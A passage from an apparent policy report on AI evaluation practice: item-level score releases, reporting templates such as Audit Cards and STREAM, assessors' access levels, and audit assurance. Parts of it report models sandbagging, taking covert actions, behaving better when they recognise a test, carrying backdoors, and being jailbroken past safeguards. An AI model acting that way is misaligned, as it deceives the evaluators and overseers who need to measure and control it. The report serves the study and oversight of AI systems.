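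√(25 + 10 − 15²/500)/500 ≈ 1.2 points,

and chance is a much less likely explanation. The analyst has learned more from the same runs.

To check whether they could reproduce published scores, Batzner and colleagues reran three open models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, and compared the results item by item. On one benchmark, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, the published and new runs each had 1,000 examples with identical ID numbers but no examples in common. If the average scores had been similar, comparing them alone would have suggested a successful replication. The examples differed because an update to a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows, so the same random seed selected different products.

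On a reasoning test, Pythia-6.9B scored zero because its published outputs were empty. The model had produced answers, but each began with a line break, which the settings treated as the signal to stop. The new run used different software and scored above zero. The team found the empty outputs in the item-level file but had to examine HELM's original logs and code to find the cause. A standard record can therefore help explain a difference in scores, but it doesn't always contain the cause.

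Some disagreement was probably just chance. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge at a temperature of 1.0, about 92% of the scores matched for each model. If a model succeeds on an item with probability p in each run, two runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

At p = 4%, this is also 92%, so a mismatch on 8% of items need not mean that either assessor made a mistake.

Item-level results can also expose bad questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* correlates models' success on each question with their success on the rest of the test. Stronger models usually do better on a good question, but on some MMLU questions the correlation was near zero or negative, which may point to an incorrect answer key or ambiguous wording. Some MMLU-Pro questions had the same problem, even though experts had reviewed them.

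The same paper examines a deduction task from bAbI, an older reasoning benchmark. The task asks which animal another animal fears. When the analysts grouped the questions by which models answered them correctly, questions in the same group mostly had the same correct answer. One group consisted of 240 questions whose answer was "sheep". The scores therefore partly measured which animals a model tended to name. As with BBQ, two assessors could have agreed on the average score without noticing this.

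### Leaked questions, faulty conversions and slow adoption

Publishing test questions makes them more likely to leak into training data. The item-level paper argues that developers can use published questions to filter their training data, and that outsiders can use item-level results to investigate suspected leaks. This argument is persuasive for benchmarks that are already public, but weak for private ones, whose value depends on secrecy. The paper therefore also accepts withholding questions, limiting access to verified researchers and delaying release.

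For private tests, an assessor could publish each item's code and score without the question. Readers could still make the paired comparison of A and B, but could not find badly worded questions. The Every Eval Ever item format currently requires the model's input, so it would need an exception for such releases.

Conversion can introduce errors. The project's converter for lm-eval-harness, a widely used evaluation program, enters zero and marks the answer as incorrect when an item has no numerical score. If a model gets 80 of 95 scored items right and five scores are missing, its accuracy falls from 84% to 80%. The automatic checks cover required fields, data types and consistency, so they would accept a plausible but false value. Someone must notice the error before contributors can correct it. They correct a record by adding a new one that links to the original, which stays in the collection.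 This would suit revisions such as Anthropic's BrowseComp correction.

Developers may not take part. Assessors already have the outputs from their runs, so they need not pay to run the model again. However, they have to convert and check the files, and much of the benefit goes to others. Batzner and colleagues try to reduce the work by accepting incomplete records and providing converters for HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect. The UK AISI and METR both use Inspect, so they could export their logs without designing a new format.

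By May 2026 the project had received more than a hundred data contributions, and volunteers had written converters for over a dozen leaderboards and benchmarks. Evaluation Cards and a separate study of benchmarks that had become too easy both used the collection as their main source of scores. OpenEval, the archive behind the item-level paper, has 10.7 million responses from 444 models but uses its own format. The two teams are working to combine their results.

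Frontier developers show less sign of adopting the format. In the project's list of organisations that supplied results, Google DeepMind accounts for 108 runs, about 0.05% of the total, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear. All three companies' models are well represented because other people tested them or copied their published scores. So far, the format has mainly helped researchers organise results after publication, when missing settings are hardest to recover.

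## Surveys of safety evaluation reports and the templates drawn from them

Developers and institutes use benchmark scores to support safety judgements, for instance that a model would give a novice little help with a biological weapon. To decide whether to believe such a judgement, readers need to know, besides the test settings, what the test can show, who ran it and how much of the system the testers could see. Two projects from 2025 checked how often reports include such facts, and each produced a template for future reports.

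### Audit Cards

In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues read 25 papers on AI evaluation to decide what a report should contain, scoring how strongly each paper recommended reporting certain facts. They sorted 24 facts into six kinds of context and three general principles: justify the methods, state the assumptions and admit the limitations. They then graded published evaluation reports, giving 2 for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal and 0 for none. The table gives the averages for the 20 reports from 2023–25 covered in the paper's first version; a later version covers 24.

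| Kind of context | What a report should include | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Expertise and background, in anonymous form if necessary | 0.75 |
| Scope | System version, threat model, and changes that would make the results obsolete | 1.25 |
| Method | Set-up, why it measures the capability, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Level of access to the system, computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
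| Integrity | How the auditors got the job, who paid them, contract terms and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Review and communication | Outside review, a contact for corrections, a plain summary and definitions | 1.10 |

These grades measure how open a report is, not how good the testing was. For example, a report could get full marks on the review criterion by disclosing that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

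Information on integrity was missing most often. Only three of the 20 reports had any, and most of it concerned the people who supplied human baselines, not the auditors. Seven reports gave some information on access or resources, but none gave enough for full marks. Twelve described the auditors' expertise, and three described their background. No report listed the changes that should lead readers to stop relying on its results.

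Seven of the 20 reports came from outside assessors (METR, Apollo Research, and the British and American government institutes). All seven scored zero on integrity, although much of an outside assessor's value comes from its independence.

Technical papers on models from Mistral and DeepSeek pull the averages down, though the developers may not have meant these papers as audit reports. The score for review overstates how much review the reports described, because that category also covers summaries and definitions. Only six reports described any kind of review.

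Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, international statements and company policies as they stood in early 2025. Eight required or recommended disclosure of facts about integrity, and two did so for access and resources. None of the six company policies covered access. An auditor could therefore have followed these documents fully and still left out the facts missing from the reports.

The team interviewed ten experts and could use eight of the interviews, which suggest that few of these omissions were deliberate. One test developer at an AI company blamed a lack of time and a belief that technical details were enough to show an evaluation's quality. Several interviewees said that people judge auditors informally, by their reputation and earlier work. That may be adequate in a field with a few assessors who know each other, but it is little help to regulators or customers outside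 the field. Two interviewees said that policymakers mostly skim the reports.

### STREAM

*Audit Cards* applies to any kind of evaluation, so its questions are broad. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers only benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Of the standard's 28 criteria, three concern the threat, nine the construction and grading of the test, three elicitation, three the model's results, five the baseline and five the interpretation. The team included staff from METR and SecureBio and consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

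For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and one point for meeting the full requirement. For example, one criterion's minimum is to explain whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, the report must also give the score ranges that would count as such evidence and disclose whether the assessors chose them before or after the test.

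McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical test on which science undergraduates score 60%. The assessors register in advance that they will take a score below 60% to mean that a model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems, since the test is easier than the real work. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill and would lead to further tests.

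Three criteria apply only if people grade the answers, and three only if a model does. Which baseline criteria apply depends on whether the test has a human baseline. A test with a human baseline has 23 applicable criteria if it uses one type of grader and 20 if it is multiple-choice.

The graders look only at the model report. A report that omits human scores loses the points for them even if the original benchmark paper includes them, because readers should find the evidence in one place. A developer may omit dangerous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

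A badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it well enough for an expert to notice the flaws. A high grade therefore does not mean that the test was good or that the model is safe.

### The reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three of STREAM's creators, applied it to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published that spring, before the standard existed (*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). All three companies had tested their models on versions of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can help with problems in laboratory procedures.

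| Report | Criteria met at least partly | Included | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | Human scores on the virology test; a clear account of changes to a second test | Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Human scores on the virology test | Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test; an example from a private test of weapons knowledge |
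| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | Human scores on the virology test |

The counts combine full and partial credit, so 11 of 20 could mean anything from 5.5 points to 11.

Of the 23 criteria in the overall tally, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully by at least one. Companies could therefore make much of the improvement Reed and colleagues want by copying what a competitor already does. No report met any of the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or specific results that would have refuted its conclusions.

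Omissions like these can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the comparison showed steady improvement. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. However, their comparison on the virology test favours the model, because the human experts had to identify every correct answer to each question, while Gemini had to pick only one.

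OpenAI also used the easier format, in which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested the two models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden real progress. SecureBio recommended the harder format only after OpenAI had published its report, so OpenAI could not have disclosed that it departed from the recommendation. It could, however, have warned that the test might no longer distinguish its strongest models.

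Anthropic's private test has 33 questions on biological weapons. Without an example, readers cannot tell whether the questions require isolated facts or planning. The small number of questions also makes scores imprecise. If a model scores 50%, the standard error is almost 9 percentage points.

Because grading a report involves judgement, two of the three analysts graded independently for most tests, and the whole team then settled disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. The analysts also invited each company's safety team to object. They had chosen companies whose reports were among the most detailed, so the typical report from that period was probably worse.

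Nobody appears to have published a STREAM grading of reports from 2026. The closest recent work is *From Claim to Check*, a 2026 conference paper covering 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, could be verified directly from the information released with them. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and lack of access to what a checker would need. The paper is a proof of concept with its own six-field rubric, so its 21% cannot be used to judge whether reporting has improved since the STREAM comparison.

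### One list of fields, applied to a published case

The two templates complement each other. The *Audit Cards* checklist covers the auditors' access, pay and contracts but omits confidence intervals and human baselines. STREAM includes both, but on the assessors' position it covers little more than the graders' affiliations and the developer's part in creating a test. Canada's department for innovation, science and economic development (ISED) published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as part of a series by members of the International Network. The paper proposes a shorter minimum list that includes both statistical uncertainty and conflicts of interest.

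Merging the three proposals gives 13 fields. The table applies them to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which the UK's AISI published in April 2026. In the evaluation, Anthropic's model attempted "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

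| Field | What readers need | What AISI's post contains |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The capability, the threat and the conclusion | The model can at least attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it has access |
| System version | The exact version and its date | The model's name only |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on or off | Blank |
| Tasks | Number, type, scoring and an example | A 32-step simulation, scored by steps completed, with details in a separate paper |
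| Baseline | Results of people or other models | An estimate of 20 hours for a person; Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, against 22 for Mythos Preview |
| Budget | Attempts, tokens, cost and working time | Ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each; cost and time blank |
| Elicitation | Harness, prompts, tools and tuning | Network access and explicit direction to attack; the rest blank |
| Validity checks | Checks for cheating and faulty tasks, and differences from real use | No active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts; checks for cheating blank |
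| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals or similar | The range between the worst and best attempts |
| Access | What the assessor could see, and for how long | Blank |
| Conflicts of interest | Funding, ties to the developer and the developer's say over the text | Blank |
| Redactions | What the assessor withheld, why, and who checked it | Blank |
| What would have changed the verdict | Results that would have supported the opposite conclusion, and when the assessor chose them | Blank |

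The post is a short public summary, and AISI's separate paper on the simulation may include some of the missing facts. Under STREAM's rule, they would still count as missing.

Omitting the model's version mattered within weeks, when AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10. Anyone who knows only the model's name could therefore quote a success rate of 30% or 60% on "The Last Ones". The increase is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since two equally capable versions would differ at least this much about 37% of the time, but the successes on "Cooling Tower" make a real improvement more likely.

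Because the post leaves out whether the safeguards were on, readers cannot tell whether refusals lowered the score or whether the released model would have done worse.

Three completions in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, assuming the attempts were independent. This uncertainty hardly affects AISI's main claim, because one genuine success shows that a model can do something, but it matters a good deal for comparisons between models. The range from worst to best attempt is a poor substitute for a confidence interval because it tends to widen as the number of attempts grows. For normally distributed results, ten attempts give a range about a third wider, on average, than five do. AISI's chart includes models with five attempts and models with ten at the full token limit, so the widths of their ranges are not directly comparable.

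The last field is the hardest to fill in. If AISI had decided beforehand that ten failures would count as evidence that the model could not complete the attack, this rule would often have missed a dangerous capability, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. Writing the rule down before the test would have exposed that weakness. AISI was appropriately cautious about the failure it did observe, noting that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computing parts of Cooling Tower, so the result was not good evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

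### How rigid a template should be

Members of the International Network agree that report templates make evaluations more transparent and easier to repeat. But according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they could not agree at their San Diego meeting on how flexible a template for outside evaluators should be, given how much evaluations vary.

Inconsistent reporting is a good reason for a strict template. The *Audit Cards* sample includes four Google DeepMind documents, whose average scores ranged from 0.56 to 1.44. If reports share fixed fields, readers can easily spot omissions and compare the same items across reports. Precise questions are also harder to answer vaguely. McCaslin and colleagues avoided questions such as how the developer created the test, and preferred to ask what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone had independently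 reviewed the answers. They expect a clear checklist to save time for teams that write reports under commercial deadlines.

ISED accepts that greater alignment helps comparison but warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation. A pass mark set by a regulator would be easy to game. On a test with 20 applicable criteria, a developer could score 80% by meeting 16 in full and omitting the four on elicitation, confidence intervals, human scores and the results that would have changed its conclusion. Different methods also need different questions. STREAM's creators do not consider it sufficient for red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, or for trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task. Long forms also take time that small assessors may need for testing.

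Most of these objections are to asking the same detailed questions about every method, or to adding up the answers into a score. They are weaker against a short list of compulsory fields, such as the system version and the terms of access, because these apply to every assessment. An assessor could write "not applicable" with a reason, which the *Audit Cards* grading would treat as full disclosure. Detailed questions could then differ between benchmarks, red-teaming and human trials. No experiment yet seems to have had assessors report the same evaluation with both a strict template and a loose one, so any estimate of the size of the gaming problem is a guess.

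### How much to disclose

Full details of a dangerous-capability test could help the people the test is meant to guard against. ISED wants assessors to disclose as much as possible by default but says they may need to withhold three things: test material with dangerous content, insights from attacks on a model's safeguards, and questions that would become less useful if developers trained on them.

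ISED proposes giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more sensitive material under controls, and the developer gets the full findings so that it can fix the weaknesses. If an assessor cannot publish a dataset, it should explain how it created and checked the data and perhaps provide artificial examples. The argument for limiting access is strong for questions about weapons or working methods of defeating safeguards, because publishing them could do irreversible harm.

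The case for fuller disclosure draws partly on other industries. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. An AI developer that alone decides what is too dangerous to publish could hide a weak test or an unwelcome result in the same way. Secrecy also prevents outside experts from finding honest mistakes.

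ISED and STREAM both accept some secrecy and differ mainly over who should check it. ISED leaves the decision about what to withhold to the assessor's careful judgement. STREAM requires a statement from an independent body that has seen the missing details, which is better protection against self-serving omissions. The statement is much stronger if the body confirms that it read the omitted questions and that they test what the report claims, rather than only that it received them. A government institute that publishes its own evaluation would also need someone else to vouch for it, perhaps another member of the Network.

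Assessors can often redact less than they might expect. STREAM's sample report includes a question about modifying a pathogen, with the names of the organism and genes and the description of the method blacked out. Readers can still see that the question requires a detailed laboratory procedure and is of about average difficulty for the test. Reed and colleagues suggest that publishing a single question would do little damage to a private benchmark.

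The facts that reports omit most often are who paid for an audit, how many days it lasted and whether the developer could edit the text. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these facts, so the risk of misuse cannot explain most of the gaps these surveys found. Confidentiality agreements may prevent some assessors from publishing them, but those assessors could at least disclose that an agreement exists and which subjects it covers.

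## How an assessor's access changes what it can find

Access terms matter most when an assessor finds nothing wrong, because the model may be safe or the assessor may have had no way to see the problem. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time. In the paper's terms, model access is "black-box" if the assessor can only send inputs and read what the model writes, "grey-box" if the assessor can also see some of the model's internals or train it further, and "white-box" if the assessor can examine and change everything inside it.

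### The public interface and the model without safeguards

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface. The results describe what ordinary users get, but they come too late to influence the decision to release the model. The company can also obstruct the testing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that AI companies can restrict users' accounts and that many block requests that might expose safety problems. When a request is refused, the assessor also can't tell what the model could have done.

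Limits on the number of requests make rare behaviour hard to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs. An assessor limited to 100 runs has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

Before release, a developer can switch off the filters that screen requests and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" version that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. An assessor can then measure what someone who defeated the safeguards would gain. The assessor needs the complete system to find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat. When OpenAI had experts attack GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, persistent testers got the model to give answers it should have withheld, but a separate classifier caught the most serious cases. Without access to the whole system, an assessor would have reported a failure rather than a success.

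An assessor also needs access to the right version of the system. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a way round GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration fault, so AISI could not check whether the changes worked. In OpenAI's other campaigns with outside testers, the final configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak those testers had found. This is some reassurance about the safeguards in general, but it does not establish whether they block AISI's attack.

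### Reasoning traces, fine-tuning and the model's internals

Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out an answer, help an assessor distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability. They may also show the model reasoning that it is being tested. An assessor who can edit the traces can measure whether this reasoning affects behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes such an experiment on OpenAI's o3. Removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Recognising a test had therefore made o3 look better behaved than it was.

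Fine-tuning is further training on examples the assessor chooses. It can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, so it gives a better idea of the most a model could do. This is especially relevant if customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves. However, fine-tuning may also raise a model's score by teaching it something new. This is less likely if a few examples produce a large gain.

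An assessor with grey-box access may also see log-probabilities, which give the model's probability for each possible next word. If the model has a 0.1% chance of beginning its answer with "Yes", the assessor can read that from a single request instead of sampling thousands of answers. This helps less with long tasks, where a dangerous outcome may depend on hundreds of steps.

White-box access adds activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it produces an answer, and gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output. These can reveal things the model doesn't write down. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, while the rate for awareness stated in the reasoning was 0.8%. White-box access also makes it easier to find backdoors, which are hidden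 behaviours that only a particular input triggers. An assessor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by testing inputs one by one.

### Documents, staff and time

An assessor that has information about the training data can better predict what a model may have learned and decide where to test hardest. It can also use the developer's own test results to see whether its findings are unusual. A summary of those results is much weaker evidence. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR had to take OpenAI's word for this, but could have checked it if it had been given the full reports and transcripts.

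The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, distinguishes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) between reviewing a test's design and rerunning it. It explains that a reviewer with the right documents can notice that a test of weapons skills really measures general biology, but will miss faults that appear only when the test runs. An assessor who reruns the test may find those faults, but an exact rerun will repeat any mistake in the design. Catching both kinds of fault requires access to the documents and the model.

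Some risks depend on the company as much as on the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples: whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. An assessor can learn about these from internal records and staff interviews, but not from testing the final model. Tests just before release also come too late to prevent harm that an earlier version causes inside the company, which is one argument for embedding outside assessors in the company during development.

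Assessors with one to three weeks of access can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They rarely have time to design new tests, build a suitable harness or repeat failed runs. A longer period gives them time for this work, but the developer may keep changing the model, so the version they test may differ from the one the developer releases.

Extra access of one kind can only partly make up for a lack of another. Log-probabilities save time by reducing the number of runs an assessor needs. But a team with four days still can't read thousands of pages of internal reports, and a team limited to the public interface may not find a backdoor even with a full description of the training data.

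### Two verdicts on GPT-5.5

Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", shows how the same answers can support different verdicts. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* had earlier reported that GPT-5 would sandbag to avoid losing capabilities. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag in any of Apollo's tests of this type. It answered every question correctly in two of them and scored 99.6% in a third, where it had an incentive to score below 50%.

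An assessor who saw only these answers would probably conclude that GPT-5.5 performs as well as it can even when it has a reason not to. The assessor would then naturally trust the model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities too.

Apollo could also read the model's reasoning. In the third test, 52% of samples showed signs of test awareness, compared with none without the incentive. In some samples, the model explicitly called the exercise a sandbagging or deception test. An assessor who could read the reasoning would therefore conclude that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag here, but that this may have been because it knew it was being observed. The result would be much weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a test it did not recognise.

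The traces also allow a further check. If each sample was one question, the model got at most 0.4% of them wrong. Even if all the errors came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of recognition, its accuracy on those samples was at least

1 − 0.004/0.48 ≈ 99.2%.

GPT-5.5 also answered correctly when it didn't clearly show that it recognised the test, which restores some of the reassurance that the 52% figure took away. But the model may still have recognised the test in those samples without writing it down. An assessor could investigate this by examining the model's activations, or by editing its reasoning as in the o3 experiment.

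The contrast between 52% and zero also suggests that the model recognised the test from the incentive itself. A more realistic scenario might reduce the problem without any extra access, though a capable model may recognise that as a test too.

Traces could become less informative in newer models. Forkast quotes Apollo's point about GPT-5.6 Sol that a lower rate of stated awareness can mean either that the model is less aware or that its awareness is harder to see. Forkast favours the second explanation because Sol reasoned more often than its predecessor about how it would be graded. That is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the model was hiding anything.

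### Access Levels and the EU Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess models that may pose systemic risks. They are exempt if a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, such as computing power. They may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission.

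The Code also requires high scientific and technical rigour, including internal validity (the result is correct for the setting tested), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside that setting) and reproducibility. Evaluators must elicit the model's abilities in a way that minimises the risk of sandbagging. Poor access makes these duties difficult to meet. An assessor who can't see whether the model recognised the test has little basis for claiming external validity, and nobody can reproduce the result if the developer withdraws the tested version.

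Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the Code is less specific about model access. It defines "appropriate" by reference to best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an Access Level for each of these three standards. Each level includes all the access in the levels above it in the table.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
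|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, reasoning traces, training checkpoints, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, sampling methods, log-probabilities, responses of the filters | Tool configurations, settings, detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
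| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards an objective the assessor defines, full access to the filters | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, rules for staff access | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the evaluation. They believe developers could already offer AL2 without much risk to security.

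The levels are useful shorthand, but the paper's mapping of them onto the Code is an interpretation, and the boundary of AL3 is open to dispute. The paper places activations and gradients beyond the state of the art because, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on closed models. However, the Future of Life Institute's summary lists both as examples of adequate access under the Code. Apollo Research, writing with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), wants state-of-the-art access to include activations for tests related to loss of control. If regulators agreed, a developer that offered only AL2 for such a test would fall short of the Code.

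Apollo also proposes that outside evaluators should normally get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers. Unlike a fixed list of access types, this rule wouldn't need regular revision as methods change. Apollo would benefit from the rule as an evaluator, but the argument doesn't depend on that. If a developer needed the model's activations to be confident in its own conclusion, an outsider without them can't properly check that conclusion.

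### AI Assurance Levels

An Access Level describes what the assessor received, while an assurance level describes how far readers can rely on the conclusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on information from the company. It corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
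- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
- **AAL-3** takes still less for granted and covers the company's systems, procedures and risks more fully.
- **AAL-4** involves continuous verification and can rule out significant deception by the company.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons.

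Suppose two auditors check whether a company's staff can use a dangerous model without supervision. The AAL-1 auditor reads the policy, accepts the company's assurance that staff follow it and finds no problem. The AAL-2 auditor inspects the access records and finds three breaches. The labels show readers that the favourable finding depends on an assumption that the other auditor checked.

Two reports with the same finding can also deserve different degrees of confidence. Suppose one company in five has a serious flaw. A shallow audit finds an existing flaw 30% of the time, a deep one finds it 90% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. After a clean shallow audit, the chance of a flaw is still

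(0.2 × 0.7)/(0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%.

If a deep audit finds no serious flaw, the chance that one exists is about 2%. Readers who saw only the words "no serious flaw found" would treat that report and one from a shallower audit alike.

The levels do not yet come with numbers like these, because Brundage and colleagues define them by what readers have to assume rather than by measured detection rates. Nobody can say how much more likely an AAL-2 audit is than an AAL-1 audit to find a given flaw. Companies and auditors could start measuring this by planting flaws and seeing which audits find them. A label also needs an expiry condition, and Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, for example because the company has changed the system.

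### How unequal access was, and what has changed

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared external testing at eight developers, drawing partly on their survey answers. The table shows the deepest access and longest period that any outside assessor had before release.

| Developer and model | Deepest access | Longest period | Assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release versions through an interface | Not stated | UK AISI and Apollo |
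| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Over 2 and up to 3 weeks | Nine named organisations |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model with filters off | Over 3 and up to 5 weeks | Not named |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Over 5 weeks | Not named |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Not stated | A Chinese government-affiliated academy |
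| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

None of the eight developers reported white-box access. Three had no entry, which may mean they disclosed nothing rather than that nobody tested their models. Charnock and colleagues supply one missing detail, reporting that UK AISI and Apollo had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI gave assessors at most 15 business days, which is also below the Code's 20.

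xAI's answer was the most generous on time, at more than 25 business days. It conflicts with the statement by Charnock and colleagues two months later that no developer appeared to have given more than 20. Because xAI did not name its assessors, outsiders can't ask them which is right. The terms also differed in less obvious ways. Google and xAI capped the number of requests, while Z.ai reported no cap. At Google, outside testers chose their own methods, but company staff then rated the severity of what they found and wrote the reports. A reader who learned only that all these companies had used external testing would have missed most of this.

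Some assessors have since gained deeper access, but access has not become more even. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an unpaid AVERI audit involving Google DeepMind. The audit used a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that lets an auditor analyse sensitive material without the company handing it over. NPR reports that six technology companies signed a White House document in September 2026 that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of embedded work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

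Access has also narrowed in some cases. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). SecureBio had four business days with Astra, which was shorter than the longest period OpenAI allowed for GPT-5 a year earlier. These are isolated cases, and nobody has yet repeated the 2025 comparison in a way that would show the overall trend.

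### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons not to give every assessor full access. The Frontier Model Forum argues that exact replication may be impossible if it would reveal a company's intellectual property or requires technical infrastructure that the company can't share securely. It adds that the work takes staff time and computing power, and that few organisations can do it safely.

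Giving an assessor access can create security risks. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. A dishonest assessor could use a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack, and one who works for several developers might unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government document, also identifies a risk to people whose private information is in the data.

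Many of these risks are manageable. Assessors can run white-box tests through a controlled interface while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay on the developer's servers. Companies can also use temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and logs of who connected. These logs need limits because recording an assessor's questions could breach the Code. Enclaves protect both sides better. However, Charnock and colleagues caution that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that privacy-preserving tools need to become more efficient for large computations.

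The objection is therefore strongest for copies of the weights and full training details. It is much weaker for reasoning traces shared under a confidentiality agreement or an extra two weeks of testing, although longer tests may delay a release. The Forum also wants riskier models to be assessed in more depth. That is sensible in principle, but the developer would often have to judge a model's risk before any outsider had tested it.

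### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that evaluation results are useful now that leading companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. Even an assessor with full access can learn little from a badly designed test.

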